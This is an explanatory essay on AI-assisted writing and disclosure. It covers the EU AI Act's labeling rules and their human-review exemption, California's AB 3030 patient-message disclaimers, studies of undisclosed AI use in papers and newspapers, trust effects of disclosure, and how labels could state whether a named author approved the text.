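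An edit stops being standard if it materially affects the text's meaning, style or intent. Changing "was associated with" to "reduces" would therefore go beyond standard editing, even if the epidemiologist had asked only for grammar corrections. The test is sensible, because Liao and colleagues found that even polishing softened some claims. But it depends on the edit's result, so somebody has to compare the two versions to apply it.

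The labeling duty in Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-manipulated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. These include public health and scientific developments that people may want to debate, so an article about preventing falls would probably qualify. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper website's AI summary of a human-written article about a town council's decision. A chatbot's answer that only one user can see doesn't count as published. The chat tools that publishers are adding to papers may therefore not be covered, though a separate rule requires tool makers to ensure that people know they are talking to an AI.

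The organization has to add the label, not the individual employee. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists journalists among the employees who don't count as separate users of the AI. It also says an organization remains responsible if contractors run the AI on its behalf and under its control, so a publisher presumably couldn't avoid the duty by leaving the rewriting to a production company.

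There is a large exception. A publisher needs no label if a person has reviewed the text, or an editor has exercised control over it, and somebody holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission interprets this fairly strictly:

- The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts.
- A spelling check, a quick approval or a review by another AI isn't enough.
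- The publisher should make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.
- If AI substantively changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies.

The last point matters most for experts. Academic peer review counts as human review, but an AI-written summary added after the epidemiologist's paper has passed peer review would need its own review. So would an AI copyedit that changed her claims after the editor had approved the paper.

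The labeling duty has applied since August 2, 2026, but publishers don't have to label older text. Makers of AI systems that were already on the market had until December 2 to start marking their output. Breaking either rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

In July, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the transparency guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready. The official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted. As of its last update on November 5, the page offered them in 23 languages.

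### California's rule for patient messages

California's AB 3030 covers doctors' offices, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. According to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California AB 3030 (AI Health Care Services)*, a letter or email must begin with a prominent disclaimer that AI generated it, and an online chat must display the disclaimer throughout. Both must also give patients clear instructions for reaching a human. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt.

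None of this applies if a licensed or certified health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. Legislators amended the bill to clarify this exemption, according to the Medical Board of California (2024), which has jurisdiction over doctors who break the law. The law took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the National Law Review, and the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) still listed it as existing law in August.

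The table compares the two European duties with California's.

| Rule | Correcting grammar | Rewriting that changes the meaning | Writing new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU marks, from tool makers | Exempt | Required | Required |
| EU labels, from publishers | Probably not required | Required without human review and editorial responsibility | Required without human review and editorial responsibility |
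| California disclaimers, from health care providers | Probably not required | Unclear | Required without review by a licensed provider |

The grammar entries for the second and third rules are only probable. The Commission spells out the exemption for standard editing only when it discusses tool makers' marks. AB 3030 covers messages that AI "generates" and doesn't address AI edits to a message that a doctor wrote.

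### Both exemptions rely on human review

Exempting reviewed text from disclosure makes some sense. If every message that used a little AI had a disclaimer, patients would soon stop reading disclaimers. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to have someone check the drafts. And a doctor who has read a message carefully and agrees with it can fairly send it as her own.

But the exemptions remove the warning on the assumption that review makes the text safe, which is poorly supported. In Biro and colleagues' experiment, doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors in AI drafts. A doctor who read such a draft, missed the error and sent it would apparently meet AB 3030's condition, so the patient would get the wrong advice without a disclaimer. Carolyn Metnick, a health care lawyer, advised hospitals not to let review become a rubber stamp, and mentioned concerns that the exemption could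 give patients a false sense of security.

California's legislators have since heard a similar argument for another bill, AB 1979, which was before a state senate committee in July 2026. The bill's sponsor in the legislature, quoted in an analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they had help from a systematically biased AI. The study was about diagnosis rather than editing, but it is further evidence that having a person involved doesn't reliably remove an AI's errors.

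The European test is better because it requires fact-checking, but it is harder to enforce because someone would have to find out how carefully an editor had read an unlabeled text.

Neither exemption requires review by the person whose name is on the text. In Europe, a newspaper can publish an AI version of a reporter's story under the reporter's name without a label if an editor has reviewed it. In California, any licensed provider can review a message, so a message signed by a doctor who hasn't seen it could go out without the disclaimer if a nurse has reviewed it. Both rules cover what readers should be told about a text's origin and leave the named expert's consent to other law.

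### How often people disclose AI use

He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later, and they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. That ratio implies AI use in roughly 17% of papers.

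They estimated AI use from the adjectives in papers' abstracts, because LLMs use some adjectives much more often than people do. For each adjective, the method treats a group of abstracts as a mixture:

> observed frequency = (1 – α) × human frequency + α × AI frequency

α is the share of AI text in the group. Suppose "pivotal" accounts for one in every 1,000 adjectives in human writing and nine in AI writing. If it accounts for three in a journal's recent abstracts, then 3 = (1 – α) × 1 + α × 9, so α is 0.25. The method finds the value of α that best fits all the adjectives together.

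This gives an estimate for the group but can't identify which papers used AI. If "pivotal" became fashionable among human authors, α would rise even if no one used AI. He and Bu warn that formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers could also cause false alarms. Their results correlated strongly with those of two other methods based on word frequencies (0.94 and 0.98) and less strongly with those of ZeroGPT, a commercial detector (0.66). These correlations support the upward trend more than the exact level.

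The 0.1% figure probably understates how often authors disclose AI use. He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments, but some journals ask for them just before the references, in a cover letter or in the submission system. The word counts also don't show whether an author had AI write the paper or only polish her English, which some journals may not expect her to disclose. Still, even if the true rate were ten times as high, most AI use would go undisclosed.

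Requiring disclosure doesn't seem to have helped much. About two-thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with an AI policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one. The comparison is rough because there were so few disclosures and there are no dates for when each policy began. He and Bu also found that AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without. This is a weaker criticism of the policies than their title suggests, since most of them allow AI and require only disclosure.

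Newspapers also rarely disclose AI use. Russell and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector, to check 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published between June and September 2025. It flagged 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-generated. The researchers read 200 of the flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use.

They also found that Pangram flagged 4.6% of that summer's opinion pieces in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, compared with 0.7% of the papers' other articles. The flagged opinion pieces came mostly from occasional contributors, including politicians, executives and scientists, while regular columnists had rates below 0.5%. Guest contributors are often named experts in the sense used here, and readers value their articles partly as evidence of what the contributors think.

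Pangram rarely flags human writing by mistake. The company reports that it wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and independent researchers measured 0.08%. Russell and colleagues tested it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate, fewer than 200 of the 17,059 flagged news articles would be false alarms. But Pangram flagged only about 1% of the opinion pieces over the full three years, so perhaps one flag in ten was wrong, which is too many to justify accusing a particular contributor. Some of the researchers work for Pangram, but another detector, GPTZero, agreed with it on 88% of a test set.

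These rates cover only human text that Pangram wrongly flags, not AI text that it misses. Pangram also classed more than 40% of the flagged news articles as a mixture of human and AI writing, and it can't show what the AI did in them. An article may contain AI text without the reporter's knowledge. In the Calexico Chronicle, a California newspaper, Russell and colleagues found an article that appeared to be human-written except for a quotation. They think the person quoted probably used AI to produce it. That person may have fully approved the words, but readers would have assumed the person wrote them.

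Readers have some reason to want to know whether an article is AI-generated. The researchers found at least one hallucinated claim, such as a fabricated quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of 100 articles that Pangram had classed as AI-generated and in five of 100 that it had classed as human-written. Small local papers used AI more and may also have fewer people to check facts, so AI may not explain the whole difference.

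A third source, Glynn's (2024) *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, analyzes 500 examples from Academ-AI, a collection of papers identified mainly by odd phrases typical of a chatbot. Such phrases can be strong evidence in a particular paper, but this method misses authors who deleted them, so the collection can't show how common undisclosed use is. The examples do show that editors and reviewers can overlook even obvious traces of AI. Glynn also found that such papers seemed to appear more in journals with higher citation counts and higher fees.

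### Why people stay silent

Some authors don't know the rules or can't tell whether a grammar check counts. He and Bu suggest that others fear harsher treatment by reviewers. That fear is reasonable, because disclosing AI use can make others trust a person less.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found that disclosing AI use reduced trust across a range of tasks. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers who disclosed it 20% less. People who often used AI themselves reacted the same way. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it mandatory prevented the loss of trust.

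Schilke and Reimann also found that people are trusted even less if someone else exposes their AI use than if they disclose it themselves. That ought to encourage disclosure, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose an author would lose 18% of her readers' trust by disclosing and 30% by being exposed. She would then lose less trust on average by staying silent, unless her chance of exposure was above 60%. Most authors' chance is lower than that because detectors make too many mistakes about individual texts.

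If every author had to disclose, none would lose trust compared with the others. A journal could get closer to this by asking every author to state whether or not she used AI. An author who used it would then have to lie to conceal it, which most people find harder than leaving something out. Russell and colleagues recommend a similar policy for guest contributors to newspapers.

In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, people who claimed authorship of text they didn't feel they owned gave similar reasons whether they believed the ghostwriter was an AI or a person. Participants felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, but not when the AI had personalized it for them. Many people may therefore leave out an AI's help, as they would a ghostwriter's, because they don't see it as something to disclose, rather than because they have weighed the consequences. The two experiments had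 only 30 and 96 participants and date from 2023, before most people had much practice with these tools.

### When a label costs little trust

Newer evidence suggests that disclosure doesn't always reduce trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) had people read short news articles that AI had either lightly edited or largely written. Participants first read articles without a label. Then half read articles with a one-line label, and half read articles with a label of several sentences.

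The one-line label didn't lower trust in the fictional news outlet, which readers scored 10.3 out of 15 with the label and 9.9 without one. The outlet also scored 9.9 with the detailed label, but trust in individual lifestyle articles fell from 9.9 to 9.2. Trust in political articles hardly changed. Readers said they would subscribe to the outlet in 50% of sessions without a label, 44% with the one-line label and 28% with the detailed one. Still, 22 of the 34 readers preferred the detailed label.

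The study does not show that publishers should keep labels short. The short label for lightly edited articles said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which some readers may have found too vague to understand. The detailed label for the same articles mentioned structuring the content, refining the language and suggesting fact-checks. It therefore disclosed more AI use as well as more detail, and either could have lowered trust. The study was also small, and the unlabeled articles always came first.

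Six of the original 40 participants didn't notice or read the label in at least one session, even though the researchers had told them to read it. The researchers excluded those six from the results. Readers of a news site, who aren't told to look for labels, probably miss them more often.

Readers should trust an AI summary less if it is less reliable than the article. But a general warning can reduce trust in accurate and inaccurate text alike. Prajod and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false. In another study they cite, listing an article's sources reduced the loss of trust, perhaps because readers could then judge the article by more than its label.

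### What a useful label contains

Readers learn very little from a bare label such as "AI-assisted". On the epidemiologist's paper, it could mean that she used a chatbot to correct her punctuation or that the publisher rewrote her conclusions. Readers will probably assume that she used the AI, since hers is the only name on the page, and she may lose their trust over something the publisher did. McClatchy's label "Produced with AI assistance" had the same weakness.

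A label on an AI summary of her paper could read:

> The publisher used an AI tool to write this summary. An editor checked it against the article. The author has not seen it.

If she had used AI on the article herself, the label might be:

> The author used an AI tool to correct the grammar and approved every change.

Readers can learn from either label what the AI did, who used it, and whether the author agreed to the result. One advantage of the first label is that it is rather unflattering to the publisher, which gives the publisher a reason to send the author the summary rather than print "The author has not seen it."

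No study described here has tested labels like these. The detailed labels in the experiment by Prajod and colleagues mentioned review by human editors but not approval by a named author, because the articles had no such author. A good test would show readers the same summary with one of three labels: a bare one, one stating that the author had approved the summary, and one stating that she hadn't. The researchers could plant errors in some summaries and measure whether the labels helped readers spot them and whether the labels made readers trust the text less.

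Long notices are a problem, especially on a phone. Fifteen of the readers in the experiment suggested designs that would show a short notice first and more detail on request. That would suit the summary, which could have "AI summary, not reviewed by the author" above it and the rest behind a link. Where European law requires a label, the short notice would still have to disclose the AI use, because the Commission doesn't accept a disclosure hidden behind layers of menus.

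The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers publishers an EU icon in three variants. A standard icon is easy to recognize in any language, but a publisher would need to add words to say whether the author had approved the text.

Publishers also need records to write an accurate label. Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters keep notes on their AI use while they work. A publisher that labels a text "approved by the author" should keep the version the author approved, and remove the label if anyone later runs the text through another model. Otherwise the publisher would be claiming an approval she never gave, which is worse than having no label.

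Even an accurate label doesn't correct errors in the text. A reader who learns that the epidemiologist hasn't seen a summary still can't tell which sentence is wrong. Elsevier labeled its box about Madison Williams-Hoffman's paper as AI-generated, but the number in it was wrong.

Labeling a summary can't replace consent either. If the epidemiologist objects to the summary, telling readers that she hasn't seen it makes the publisher more honest but doesn't address her objection. To address it, the publisher would have to ask her before publishing, when she could also correct any errors.
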